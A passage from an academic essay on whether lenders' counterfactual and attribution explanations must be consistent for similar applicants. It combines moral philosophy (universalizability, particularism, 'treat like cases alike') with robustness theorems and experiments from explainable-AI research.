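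This check works well against people who make exceptions in their own favour, but it is much weaker for a credit model. Two applicants nearly always differ in at least one feature, and a loan officer who imagined owing 3,010 might still accept the threshold because it has to be set somewhere.

Alasdair MacIntyre objected that some moral judgements aren't meant to apply to other people. His example, taken from Sartre, is a student in wartime France who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student might make his choice without thinking that others in his position should do the same. LeMasters isn't persuaded, because MacIntyre doesn't address Hare's underlying argument about the meaning of moral words. Even if MacIntyre is right, a lender can't claim the student's exemption, since it applies one policy to thousands of people.

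### Justifiability to each person

A lender could satisfy Hare's requirement by applying the same rule to everyone, even if the rule burdens some people for no good reason. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), requires more. Roughly, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle come from individuals and rest on what people in a given position generally have reason to want.

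Suppose the principle is that a lender may tell each refused applicant only the nearest route to approval. People in A's position could reasonably object that many of them would find it easier to save 9,500 than to earn 9,000 more, and that the lender could easily mention saving as well. But this objection, like the earlier complaint about undisclosed alternatives, doesn't depend on what the lender told B.

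Applicants do have reason to want a way to check that the lender treats them alike. That is a reason to publish the rule, from which they would learn far more than from two matching letters. Under contractualism, the lender must have a justification it can defend to A and one it can defend to B. These may differ, because A and B may have different objections.

### Features that count in one case and not in another

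Schauer, Hare and Scanlon all expect reasons to apply beyond a single case. But the moral particularist Jonathan Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, defends what he calls the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite.

His simplest example is about belief. If something looks red to a person, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. But if she thinks a drug is making blue things look red to her and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The appearance no longer supports "red" at all, rather than supporting it but being outweighed by other evidence.

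Similarly, a promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if someone extracted it by force. Dancy calls the absence of force an enabling condition, which must hold for the promise to be a reason but isn't itself a reason to keep it.

The lender's decision tree from the previous section behaves like this. A low income counts against the applicant who owes 2,990 but makes no difference for the one who owes 3,010, because even a very high income wouldn't get him a loan without more savings. Owing less than 3,000 is the enabling condition for income to count. If Dancy is right that reasons often work this way, giving the two applicants different reasons doesn't by itself show that the lender's justification is defective.

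Some of Dancy's opponents reply that an enabling condition is really part of the reason. The full reason for the first refusal would then be a debt below 3,000 combined with an income below 50,000, and this combination counts against every applicant it fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports the worry that the more facts a reason includes, the less often the same reason recurs. A full reason covers many applicants when there are three tests, but with hundreds of features it might cover only one, and then nobody could use it to compare two cases.

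Others accept holism but deny that it threatens principles, because a principle can specify when each feature counts. Dancy answers that such principles would be "cosmic accidents". That worry may be fair in ethics, but it hardly applies to a credit model, which is a fixed rule. The tree is holistic and also specifies exactly when income matters.

In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity and Holton discuss a middle position, weak particularism, which holds that some considerations vary in this way while others always count in the same direction. This seems right for lending. A low chance of repayment presumably always counts against a loan. Income matters because of what it indicates about repayment, so its importance can vary with the applicant's other circumstances. A lender could then defend weighting income differently in two cases by showing that it predicts repayment in only one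 of them.

Dancy grants that if a feature counts in one case and not in a broadly similar one, something has to explain this, presumably another difference between the cases. Philosophers still disagree about how much of the explanation the person judging has to supply. A generalist may demand a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist may accept some reason for treating them differently. It might even be enough for a relevant difference to exist without anyone being able to identify it.

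That last standard is too weak for lending. Whenever a deterministic model treats two applicants differently, they differ in some input, and outsiders can't tell whether that difference is relevant unless the lender names and defends it. The lender can easily name the difference in the tree example, where one applicant owes 2,990 and the other owes 3,010. It would be much harder to show that income predicts repayment for people who owe the first amount but not for people who owe the second.

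### Contradictory reasons and different selections

A and B are an easier case than the applicants in the tree, because the full reason for refusing them is the same. The either-or lender refuses only people who fall short on both income and savings, and A and B both do. The explainer mentions income to A and savings to B because it reports only the smallest change that would reverse each refusal.

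A feature attribution can give A and B identical explanations of the same decisions. Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant with an income of 60,000 and savings of 30,000, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. If we replace only her income with A's, her savings still get her approved, and if we replace only her savings, her income does. If we replace both, she is refused. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders of replacement. Income contributes 0 when it is replaced first and −1 when it is replaced second, for an average of −0.5, and savings gets the same. The calculation for B produces the same two numbers.

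So A's and B's counterfactuals are different selections from one set of true reasons, whereas two explanations contradict each other if no single rule could make both true. Dancy applies the same standard of consistency when critics accuse particularists of irrationality. Consistency among beliefs requires only that they can all be true together, and he sees no argument for asking more of moral reasons.

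The explanations for A and B pass this test, as do those for the two applicants in the tree. True reports of what one model did can never contradict each other, because the model is itself a rule that makes them all true.

Contradictions can appear when a bank claims more than its explainer showed. Suppose the bank tells A that it refuses everyone who earns less than 50,000, but tells B that he would have got the loan with savings of 20,000, despite his income of 40,500. Both statements can't be true. The explainer showed only that a higher income would have been enough for A, and the bank turned this into a general requirement that its rule doesn't contain. A and B could discover the error by comparing letters. A ban on contradictions is therefore easy to defend, but a bank that reports its model faithfully and words its letters carefully will already comply.

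A bank can choose badly even among true reasons. Lazar argues that whether an explanation is adequate depends on what its audience is trying to do. By that standard, the shortest route suits an applicant who wants a loan soon, but not one who wants to contest the refusal, because she needs the whole ground for it. The bank can also be unprincipled in how it selects reasons. A and B both got the shortest route, but if the bank had told A that it always reports the shortest route and then given B the longer one, B could complain that it hadn't followed its own policy.

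A narrower version of the premise holds. A lender that cites a consideration to justify its decision in one case must also treat it as a reason in similar cases, or identify a relevant difference. This requirement applies more to the lender's rule than to its letters. The either-or rule meets it, even though the explanations for A and B are radically different. The tree meets it only if the lender can defend the debt threshold. Sending matching letters wouldn't help, because the reasons would still switch at 3,000.

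An inconsistency score can't show whether a lender has met this demand. The ratio for A and B would grow without limit as they got closer together on opposite sides of the line where the shortest route changes, but the lender would still be refusing them both on the same ground.

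## Which cases count as similar

A requirement that a lender's reasons hold across similar cases means little until someone decides which cases are similar. Any two applicants match in some respects and differ in others, so a lender could escape the requirement by calling every pair different, and an applicant could apply it to any pair by calling the two alike. Inconsistency scores depend on the same decision, because they compare explanations for inputs that someone has judged similar.

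### Whether "treat like cases alike" has any content

The maxim that like cases should be treated alike comes from Aristotle's discussion of justice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. According to *Constitutional Law and Equality*, Aristotle meant it as a principle of proportion, and the idea that all people are equal had little place in his thought. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided the idea of justice into a constant part, the maxim itself, and a varying part, the criterion for deciding when cases are alike.

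The legal scholar Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the maxim "treat like cases alike" adds nothing. Before anyone can apply it, some outside value has to determine which people and which treatments are alike, and once we have that value, we already know how to treat each person. Suppose a bank accepts that it must tell every refused applicant the shortest route to approval. This determines what each applicant's letter should contain, so nobody needs to compare applicants. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, similarly calls the maxim "a largely useless tautology" unless someone supplies a substantive criterion of likeness.

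Some critics replied that Westen had shown only that the maxim is incomplete, and that it still implies that a difference in treatment matters. On this reading, A can reasonably ask the bank why B's letter differs from hers, and the bank can answer that each of them got the shortest route.

In 1997, Peters agreed with Westen that the traditional maxim is a tautology, but identified a version that isn't, in which one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat another person the same way. Oddly, this version implies that if the bank had mistakenly sent B a letter with a false explanation, it would have some reason to send A one too.

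Marmor (2004), writing about judges in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, argues that the maxim of treating like cases alike matters only where reasons leave the decision open. If the reasons that apply to two similar cases settle both of them, the rulings will be similar without the maxim. Suppose that anything from 8 to 12 years is a proportionate sentence for an armed robbery, and that one robber got 10 years. A second robber, whose case is identical in all relevant respects, gets 12. He can't complain that 12 years is too long in itself, only that it is longer than the first robber's sentence.

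Marmor considers two arguments for uniform sentences. They would reassure a defendant that the judge wasn't prejudiced, and they would make the law more predictable. He finds neither argument decisive. Published reasons and appeals are probably better protection against bias, since a biased judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. Predictability also makes the law rigid, and there is little value in letting criminals forecast their exact punishment.

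The rule "report the shortest route" settles most counterfactuals, unlike the robber's sentence, but it doesn't settle ties. An applicant whose income exceeds her savings by exactly 30,000 has two equally short routes, and the rule doesn't determine which one to report. If two such applicants with identical finances get different letters, the maxim gives a reason to object that the rule doesn't. The case for uniformity is also stronger here than in Marmor's courts, because courts may learn something by trying different rulings, while a bank loses nothing by always breaking ties the same way or by reporting both routes.

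### Measuring how close two applicants are

Researchers who test explainers have to quantify similarity, and they usually use numerical distance, which depends on the units. A and B are 0.71 apart if a thousand of income counts the same as a thousand of savings. Suppose that incomes in the bank's records typically vary by 20,000 and savings by only 2,000, and that the bank divides each feature by its typical variation, a common way to make features comparable. A and B are then 0.25 apart. A third applicant, with an income of 45,000 and the same savings as A, is 4 away from her on the first measure but only 0.2 away after scaling. He is now closer to A than B is, and his counterfactual is identical to hers.

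In research on images, two inputs usually count as similar if people can't see the difference. This test is hard to apply to loans, because anyone can see that debts of 2,990 and 3,010 differ. Whether that difference is trivial is a judgement about lending.

Testers also have to choose how to measure the distance between explanations. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024), examine a common score that counts how many of an image's most important pixels remain among the most important after a small change to the image. If every important pixel moves by one position, the score can fall sharply even though the explanation still highlights the same object. They therefore also count a pixel as a match if it is next to an important pixel in the other explanation. On two sets of small images, this raised the score from about 40 per cent to over 90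 per cent for the same explanations. A lender's test could make the same mistake by treating "salary" and "monthly income" as unrelated reasons.

A similarity measure can also take account of the model's output. Kiourti and colleagues devised a test that counts two inputs as similar only if they are close and the model gives them similar scores. This definition suits a test of an explainer, but it is a bad way to decide whether an applicant has been wronged. Suppose a model gives a woman a much lower score than a man with the same finances because she is a woman. By this definition they aren't similar, so she couldn't complain about any difference between their explanations. Greater discrimination by the model would leave her with even fewer people to compare herself with.

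Her complaint needs a measure of similarity based on the features that ought to matter. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, point out that which features matter depends on the use. Researchers studying how climate change affects sea turtles, for example, may want explanations to respond to small changes in temperature. For other uses, Wang and colleagues propose using a field's normal ranges, such as a heart rate of 60 to 100 beats per minute. Their explainer moves abnormal features to the nearest end of the normal range and lists every smallest set of such changes that would reverse the decision. If a lender's normal ranges began at 50,000 for income and 20,000 for savings, A and B would both learn that reaching either figure was enough. But unlike medical ranges, which have independent grounds, a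 lender's ranges would probably just restate its own policy.

Even a well-chosen measure has limits. Fleisher (2021), cited in Popoola and Sheppard's survey, argues that individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, doesn't by itself ensure fairness between groups. In the earlier example, employers' discrimination lowers women's incomes by 4,000. A measure based on income then puts each woman 4 away from a man who is otherwise in her position, so a lender can treat her worse and still satisfy the principle. Ehyaei and colleagues prevent this by setting the distance between the two to zero. That works only because somebody has already judged that the effects of discrimination shouldn't count, so it remains open to Westen's objection that a measure can express a judgement about fairness but can't supply one.

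### Chains of similar applicants

Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, formalise the maxim and find that it isn't vacuous. Their objection, nearly the opposite of Westen's, is that it determines the outcomes of far more cases than we would want, and in ways most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

A strict version could require the same explanation for people who need different advice. Suppose the either-or lender, which approves anyone with an income of 50,000 or savings of 20,000, refuses two people. One earns 49,000 and has savings of 5,000, so she needs only 1,000 more in income. The other earns 20,000 and has savings of 19,000, so he needs only 1,000 more in savings. We can line up 45 other refused applicants between them so that nobody is further from the next person than A is from B. If neighbours always had to get the same explanation,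 everyone in the line would get the same one, including the two at the ends.

The requirement must therefore tolerate some difference. Artelt and colleagues write individual fairness with two thresholds, which for explanations becomes

$$\text{dist}(x_1, x_2) \le \epsilon_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{dist}(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le \epsilon_2$$

where f(x) is the explanation for x. Two people count as similar if they are no more than ε₁ apart, and their explanations may then differ by up to ε₂. Small differences can now add up along the chain, so the people at the ends can get different advice. But the permitted difference is the same for near-identical applicants as for two who only just count as similar.

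It is better to limit the rate of change, which the local Lipschitz ratio measures. The two applicants at the ends of the chain are 32.2 apart and their counterfactuals are 33.5 apart, a ratio of only 1.04. On the straight line between them, the counterfactual changes more slowly than the applicant does, except at an income of about 39,600, where the nearest route switches from income to savings and the counterfactual jumps by 14.8. A limit on the rate would flag only this point in the chain. As with A and B, though, the jump is not necessarily a defect.

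### When the score measures the people

Artelt and colleagues use a measure called local instability, which doesn't divide the distance between counterfactuals by the distance between the inputs. Their theorem for linear models gives an expected squared distance of one less than the number of features. This result shows why leaving out this division matters, although they draw a different conclusion from it.

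To derive the result, let w be the direction perpendicular to the flat decision boundary, with length 1, and let w·x be the distance from x to the boundary, counted as negative on one side. The closest counterfactual is the point reached by going straight to the boundary:

$$x_{\text{cf}} = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

Now make a copy x + z by adding independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to each of the d features. Its closest counterfactual is

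$$x'_{\text{cf}} = x + z - (w \cdot x + w \cdot z)\,w$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves z − (w·z)w, which is the noise with its component along w removed. By Pythagoras, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x'_{\text{cf}} - x_{\text{cf}} \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\,(w \cdot z)^2 = d - 1$$

The squared length of z averages d because each feature contributes a variance of 1. The term w·z is the noise in a single direction, so its square averages 1.

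Artelt and colleagues call this a "curse of dimensionality" because instability grows with the number of features, d. But the copies also move further from the original as d grows, and their expected squared distance from it is d. The counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the people are.

The recommended changes hardly differ. They are −(w·x)w for the original applicant and −(w·x + w·z)w for the copy. Both are along w, and they differ only in length unless the noise has carried the copy across the boundary, in which case they point in opposite directions. The expected squared difference between them is 1, regardless of the number of features.

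| Expected squared distance between | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant and the copy | 10 | 100 |
| Their closest counterfactuals | 9 | 99 |
| The changes recommended to them | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the lender drops its either-or rule and approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 70,000. Applicants A and B both have a total of 51,500, and the closest counterfactual for each adds 9,250 to income and 9,250 to savings. The recommended changes are identical, but the counterfactuals are 0.71 apart because A and B are. Under the either-or rule, the recommended changes were 18 times as far apart as the applicants, so the advice really was inconsistent.

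Artelt and colleagues also interpret local instability as a measure of individual unfairness, and conclude that robustness and individual fairness are basically the same. The linear case is evidence against this. By their measure, explanations become eleven times as unfair when the number of features rises from 10 to 100. But the closest counterfactuals of two people on the same side of a flat boundary are never further apart than the people are, so these counterfactuals always satisfy Dwork and colleagues' condition for individual fairness when it is applied to explanations.

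### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Artelt and colleagues recommended replacing closest counterfactuals with plausible ones. A plausible counterfactual must also lie where real cases of the desired class are common, so the explainer requires a minimum estimated density of those cases. The researchers expected this to keep differences from accumulating as much across many features and to reduce the effect of irregularities in a curved boundary.

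The idea was tested on three data sets: chemical measurements of wines, measurements of breast tumours, and images of handwritten digits. Each was used to train a softmax regression, a decision tree and a classifier that compares inputs with learned prototypes. Unit Gaussian noise was then added to the test cases, and the median distance between the counterfactuals before and after the change was recorded. Distance was the sum of the absolute differences over all features.

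Plausible counterfactuals moved less in all nine comparisons. The difference was 74 to 83 per cent for wine, but only 4 to 14 per cent for the other two. Plausible counterfactuals also did better when the perturbation masked up to half of the features instead of adding noise.

We can check how much of this movement came from the noise itself. Unit Gaussian noise changes a feature by 0.80 on average, and the standard versions of these data sets have 13, 30 and 64 features. The second column below gives the expected distance between a case and its noisy copy, which is 0.80 times the number of features. The other columns give the range over the three classifiers.

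| Data | Case and noisy copy | Closest counterfactuals | Plausible counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 10.4 | 9.25–10.16 | 1.74–2.42 |
| Breast tumours | 23.9 | 23.34–24.05 | 21.42–23.11 |
| Digits | 51.1 | 53.71–57.66 | 48.78–49.46 |

For wine and tumours, the closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the cases did. They clearly moved further only for digits, by up to 13 per cent. So the high scores for closest counterfactuals mostly reflect the noise that the experimenters added, as in the theorem. The same is true of a further experiment on artificial data, in which instability rose with the number of features.

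The improvement from plausible counterfactuals is also ambiguous. An explainer that told everyone to become the same typical approved applicant would have zero instability, because its counterfactuals would never move. But the changes it recommended to two people would differ by exactly as much as the people do. Under unit noise, the expected squared distance between those changes would be d, compared with 1 for the closest counterfactuals of a linear classifier. Plausible counterfactuals probably have some of the same effect, because they draw different people towards the same dense region. They may also avoid real jumps, but these scores can't separate the two effects. A refused applicant mainly wants to know what she has to change, so a test should at least compare the recommended changes as well as the end points.

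Popoola and Sheppard's survey misreports a paper by Artelt and colleagues. According to the survey, Artelt and colleagues found that minority groups receive less robust counterfactuals, whose advice may fail if someone's details are recorded slightly wrong. But their experiments used data on wines, tumours, digits and artificial points, and did not compare demographic groups.

The survey describes some evidence for a related claim about feature attributions. In Popoola and Sheppard's experiments on recidivism data, the stability of explanations differed significantly between groups when they averaged the attributions from SHAP and LIME (p = 0.002), but not when they used SHAP alone (p = 0.96). Since the difference was significant only when they included LIME, it may have more to do with LIME than with the model.

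## Whether any method can give consistent explanations

Even if everyone agreed on which applicants are similar, a bank might not be able to give them similar explanations. For many models, an explainer that returns only the nearest counterfactual will sometimes be inconsistent, however well it searches. The usual remedy is to report several counterfactuals, which works well for applicants A and B, but someone then has to decide which ones to leave out.

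### Opposite sides of a circle

Leofante and Potyka illustrate the problem in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* with a model that gives one decision inside a circle of radius r and another outside it. Suppose it refuses everyone inside. The nearest counterfactual for a refused applicant is where a line from the centre through her position meets the circle. Two applicants on exactly opposite sides of the centre therefore get counterfactuals at opposite ends of a diameter, 2r apart, however close together the applicants are.

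Leofante and Potyka call an explainer robust if, for any two inputs with the same output that are less than ε apart,

$$D\big(E(x_1), E(x_2)\big) \le k \cdot d(x_1, x_2)$$

Here E(x) is the set of counterfactuals for x, d is the distance between two inputs, D is the distance between two sets and k is a fixed limit. When each set contains one counterfactual, D is the ordinary distance between them. If the radius is 10 and the applicants are 0.2 apart, their counterfactuals are 20 apart, which is 100 times as far. If the applicants are 0.02 apart, their counterfactuals are still 20 apart, which is 1,000 times as far. No value of k is large enough for every pair. A better search wouldn't help, because the explainer has already found the nearest counterfactual for each applicant.

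### Why advice must sometimes jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a more general result that covers both feature attributions and counterfactuals. A counterfactual counts as an attribution because the changes it recommends, x′ − x, also give each feature a number.

They assume that a person can change her features by at most a total distance δ and is satisfied if the new output is good enough for her. T(x) is the set of points that a person at x can reach and that would satisfy her. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, whenever T(x) isn't empty,

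$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x)$$

This standard is lenient because the attribution only has to point towards some change that would work, and it can be of any length. If no change within reach would work, the attribution can be anything. The standard for robustness is also lenient, since it only requires φ to be continuous, meaning that φ never jumps but can still change very fast.

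The theorem says that for any δ and any threshold for being satisfied, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both standards. It makes three assumptions:

- Whether a person is satisfied depends only on the model's output before and after the change.
- Some change in the output would satisfy someone whom the original output doesn't.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than δ along which people are free to move.

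The example of a lender that approves requests for up to 5,000 or at least 15,000, but nothing in between, shows how the proof works. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most 6,000. Someone who asks for 7,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so the attribution must be negative. Someone who asks for 13,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so it must be positive. Between 9,000 and 11,000, either change works. A continuous attribution must therefore pass through zero somewhere in that range. An applicant at that point could get a loan by asking for either less or more, but an attribution of zero doesn't indicate either direction.

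The same reasoning applies to the either-or lender that refused A and B, which approves anyone with an income of 50,000 or savings of 20,000. Suppose nobody can change their finances by more than 10,000. An applicant with an income of 41,000 and no savings can get approved only by raising their income, while one with an income of 30,000 and savings of 11,000 can do so only by raising their savings. If we move gradually from the first applicant to the second through A's and B's positions, the advice has to switch somewhere. Recommending a bit of both can't make the switch gradual, because A would have to add 9,000 to each, a straight-line distance of about 12,700, which is over the limit.

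If everyone could save another 20,000, the conflict would disappear, because the bank could tell every refused applicant to save until they had 20,000. That advice would be true and consistent, but terrible for an applicant who earns 49,000 and has no savings.

Explainers whose output changes continuously with the input must therefore sometimes fail to show users how to change the model's decision. Fokkema and colleagues demonstrate this for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are both continuous, using a model that checks profile pictures for a website. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too low. For one rejected picture, both methods gave every pixel an attribution of zero, although darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

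### How many models are affected

The theorem proves only that some models have this problem. Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models that people use, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared feature added. But they note that the nearest counterfactual varies continuously if the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved points stays inside the region.

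A lender that requires an income of 50,000 *and* savings of 20,000 has a convex region. The either-or lender's region isn't convex, because it approves someone with an income of 50,000 and no savings, and someone with savings of 20,000 and no income, but refuses an applicant halfway between them.

The jumps occur only where two counterfactuals are equally near, which for the either-or lender is a line with no area, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that they affect everyone close to that line. If refused applicants were spread evenly over incomes from 30,000 to 50,000 and savings from 0 to 20,000, about 7 per cent of them would be within 500 of the line. Each would have a possible neighbour roughly that close who got the opposite advice.

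A stricter form of consistency causes problems for different models. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, consider explainers that give the same explanations to everyone with the same decision. They prove that such an explainer can't always give everyone a non-empty explanation that mentions only things the person doesn't already have. Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a job and savings. Advice to get a job is no use to a refused applicant who has one, and advice to save is no use to one who has savings. This lender has consistent nearest counterfactuals, but no single message is new to everyone it refuses. The either-or lender has inconsistent nearest counterfactuals, but "earn 50,000 or save 20,000" is new to everyone it refuses. The failure for the lender that requires both is mild, though, because being told to have a job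 one already has does little harm.

### Reporting more than one counterfactual

Leofante and Potyka's remedy is to return a set of counterfactuals. To compare two sets, they measure the distance from each counterfactual to its nearest match in the other set. They then either average these distances or take the largest distance from each set and average the two.

A and B each have two routes to approval:

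| | Income route | Savings route |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | income 50, savings 10.5 | income 41, savings 20 |
| Applicant B | income 50, savings 11 | income 40.5, savings 20 |

Each of A's counterfactuals is 0.5 from its match in B's set, so the sets are 0.5 apart on both measures. That is less than the 0.71 between the applicants and far less than the 13.4 between their nearest counterfactuals, and everything in both letters is true.

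The remedy works even for the lender whose decision tree switches from income to savings at a debt of 3,000. The applicant who owes 2,990 can qualify by earning 5,000 more, or by borrowing another 10 and saving 5,000 more. The one who owes 3,010 can qualify by saving 5,000 more, or by paying off a little over 10 and earning 5,000 more. If the lender tells each applicant about both routes, the two sets of routes nearly match. Advising the first applicant to go further into debt is absurd, but it would show her what is odd about the lender's rule.

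#### What the exhaustive explainer guarantees

Returning a set of counterfactuals doesn't generally ensure that the sets for similar people are close. Leofante and Potyka therefore define a weaker property. An explainer is weakly robust if, whenever two inputs are close enough and have the same output, the set for one includes every nearest counterfactual of the other.

They prove that an exhaustive explainer has this property. It returns every counterfactual whose distance from the applicant exceeds the minimum by no more than a tolerance ε, and the guarantee covers inputs less than ε/2 apart. Let c(x) be the distance from x to the nearest counterfactual, and let x₁′ be a nearest counterfactual for x₁. Then

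$$d(x_2, x_1') \le d(x_2, x_1) + c(x_1) \le 2\,d(x_1, x_2) + c(x_2) < c(x_2) + \epsilon$$

The first step holds because a route from x₂ to x₁′ can pass through x₁. The next holds because the lengths of two neighbours' shortest routes can't differ by more than the distance between the neighbours. Since A and B are 0.71 apart, a tolerance of 1.42 guarantees that each of them learns about the other's shortest route.

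Weak robustness doesn't require the sets to be similar overall, and the tolerance adds a new point at which explanations can change abruptly. With a tolerance of 0.5, A's savings route just qualifies, because it is exactly 500 longer than her income route. An applicant with the same income and 100 less in savings wouldn't be told about the savings route. Leofante and Potyka acknowledge that an arbitrarily small step can remove counterfactuals at the edge of the tolerance, but they prove that those further inside it are safer.

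The bigger practical problem is the length of the list. If features are continuous, infinitely many counterfactuals fall within the tolerance, such as incomes of 50,000, 50,001 and 50,001.50. If features are discrete, the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. A bank can sometimes avoid listing them all by describing a region, such as "earn at least 50,000", but a neural network's approved region may have no description that short. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method that computes whole regions of valid counterfactuals, although the method is meant to make the advice work even if people miss the target slightly.

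#### The four-step approximation

Leofante and Potyka's practical method approximates the exhaustive list with a few varied counterfactuals taken from past cases:

1. Sort the training cases that the model decides differently by their distance from the applicant.
2. Keep the nearest ones, either a fixed number or all those within some percentage of the smallest distance.
3. Go through these in order, keeping each one only if it differs enough from those already kept. The difference can be the angle between them as seen from the applicant, or the distance between them.
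4. For each remaining case, repeatedly halve the line between it and the applicant to find the point nearest to her where the decision flips.

Suppose the either-or lender's records contain three approved customers, with incomes and savings of (51, 11), (52, 12) and (40, 21) in thousands. From A's position, the first two lie in almost the same direction, so the method drops the further one. From each of the remaining two, it then moves back in a straight line towards A, stopping at about (50, 10.95) and (40.1, 20). For B, it stops at (50, 11) and (40.05, 20). The two sets are only about 0.05 apart, closer than the sets of exact routes. As with plausible counterfactuals, part of the improvement comes from pulling both applicants towards the same customers. A's advice also includes 450 more in savings, which she doesn't need if she earns 50,000.

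### The comparison with DiCE

Leofante and Potyka compared their method with DiCE, which also returns a varied set of counterfactuals. They used medical records to predict diabetes, traffic and weather measurements to predict high levels of nitrogen dioxide (NO2), and data about online articles to predict popularity. For each data set, they trained a small neural network and explained test cases, then slightly noisy copies that had the same output. Each method could return at most five counterfactuals. The table gives average results in straight-line distance, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

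| Data and method | Average set distance | Maximum set distance | Distance from the case | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, four-step method | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes, DiCE | 0.18 | 0.38 | 1.06 | 75 |
| NO2, four-step method | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| NO2, DiCE | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 129 |
| News, four-step method | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| News, DiCE | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 340 |

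The four-step method did better on every measure in the table and was more than a thousand times faster. But its results varied a lot between cases. On the diabetes data, the maximum set distance averaged 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

I would expect some of the gain in consistency to come from proximity alone.

The four-step counterfactuals were about half as far from the case as DiCE's, and counterfactuals close to the case can differ less from one another. Relative to distance from the case, the four-step method's maximum set distance was larger than DiCE's on all three data sets. Both methods also return sets, so the experiment doesn't measure how much consistency a bank gains by giving several counterfactuals instead of one.

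### Newer methods

Few researchers have worked on this problem. Of the 35 methods in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, only five deal with similar inputs, while 18 deal with changes to the model. Recent work has often kept the focus on model changes. For example, *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares six robust methods, and all its tests change the model.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent claim in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*. They object that the four-step method can't guarantee stability and may expose other customers' data. Their method, LAPACE, trains a neural network to learn a few typical approved cases, called prototypes, and gives each applicant a path of gradual changes towards every prototype. They describe the method as perfectly robust to changes in the input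 because everyone's paths end at the same prototypes.

The end points match, but applicants still need different changes to reach them. Most people would also prefer to stop at the first approved point on a path, which the guarantee doesn't cover. LAPACE doesn't refute Fokkema and colleagues' theorem either, because a prototype can be further away than an applicant is able to go.

Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz (2025), in *DiCE-Extended*, add a robustness term to the loss function that DiCE minimises. Their formula adds noise to the counterfactual rather than to the applicant's data, so it doesn't measure whether similar applicants get similar advice. The term also had little effect, as computed robustness varied by only about 0.0003 across the weights they tried.

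Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related result about retraining in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. They recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties. Like telling A and B about both routes, this doesn't require naming a single most important feature. But an applicant can't learn from a tie across 25 models which features the model that refused her relied on.

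### Who decides what to leave out

Longer explanations take more effort to read and leave the applicant with a harder choice. A and B can easily compare two routes, but the number of routes can grow very quickly with more features. In the worst case, an applicant with ten features outside their normal ranges could receive 252 sets of changes from Wang and colleagues' method. Leofante and Potyka chose a maximum of five counterfactuals to limit the mental effort, but they didn't test how many a person can use.

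Any limit means that someone has to choose which routes to show. In the four-step method, the choice depends on the tolerance, the required difference and the training records. If the bank has never approved anyone with a low income and high savings, its records contain no example of the savings route, and A may never hear about it. People with unusual circumstances are the most likely to lose out this way. A bank could also choose settings that hide routes it would rather customers didn't take. Hancox-Li's complaint about undisclosed alternatives would then apply to the bank's selection.

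Selection can also bring back inconsistency. Wang and colleagues warn that two similar people may receive different sets, even if each set is varied. If a bank tells A about income and overtime but tells B about savings and a co-signer, both get more advice, but their advice is no more alike.

### What an impossible standard can require

Many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, a bank that uses the either-or rule has no duty to give every applicant a single counterfactual that is both the nearest one and similar to those given to similar applicants. Fokkema and colleagues put usable advice ahead of robustness because the purpose of recourse is to help people get a different decision.

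This only partly excuses the bank. It could have avoided the conflict by choosing a model with a convex approved region, but replacing the either-or rule with one that requires both income and savings would mean refusing many safe borrowers just to make the letters consistent. However, the bank also chose to send only one counterfactual, and it could add the other route with almost no effort.

A bank can't use the theorem to excuse jumps it could have avoided, either. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, the explainer missed much easier routes because its search got stuck, which has nothing to do with the theorem. A bank that cites the theorem should have to show that the jump comes from the shape of its model's decision boundary and would remain with a perfect search.

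The theorem still allows a weaker requirement. When similar applicants have nearly the same routes to approval, the bank should tell them about the same ones or explain why it left some out. For A and B, that takes one extra sentence in each letter.

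## What people who receive explanations expect and believe

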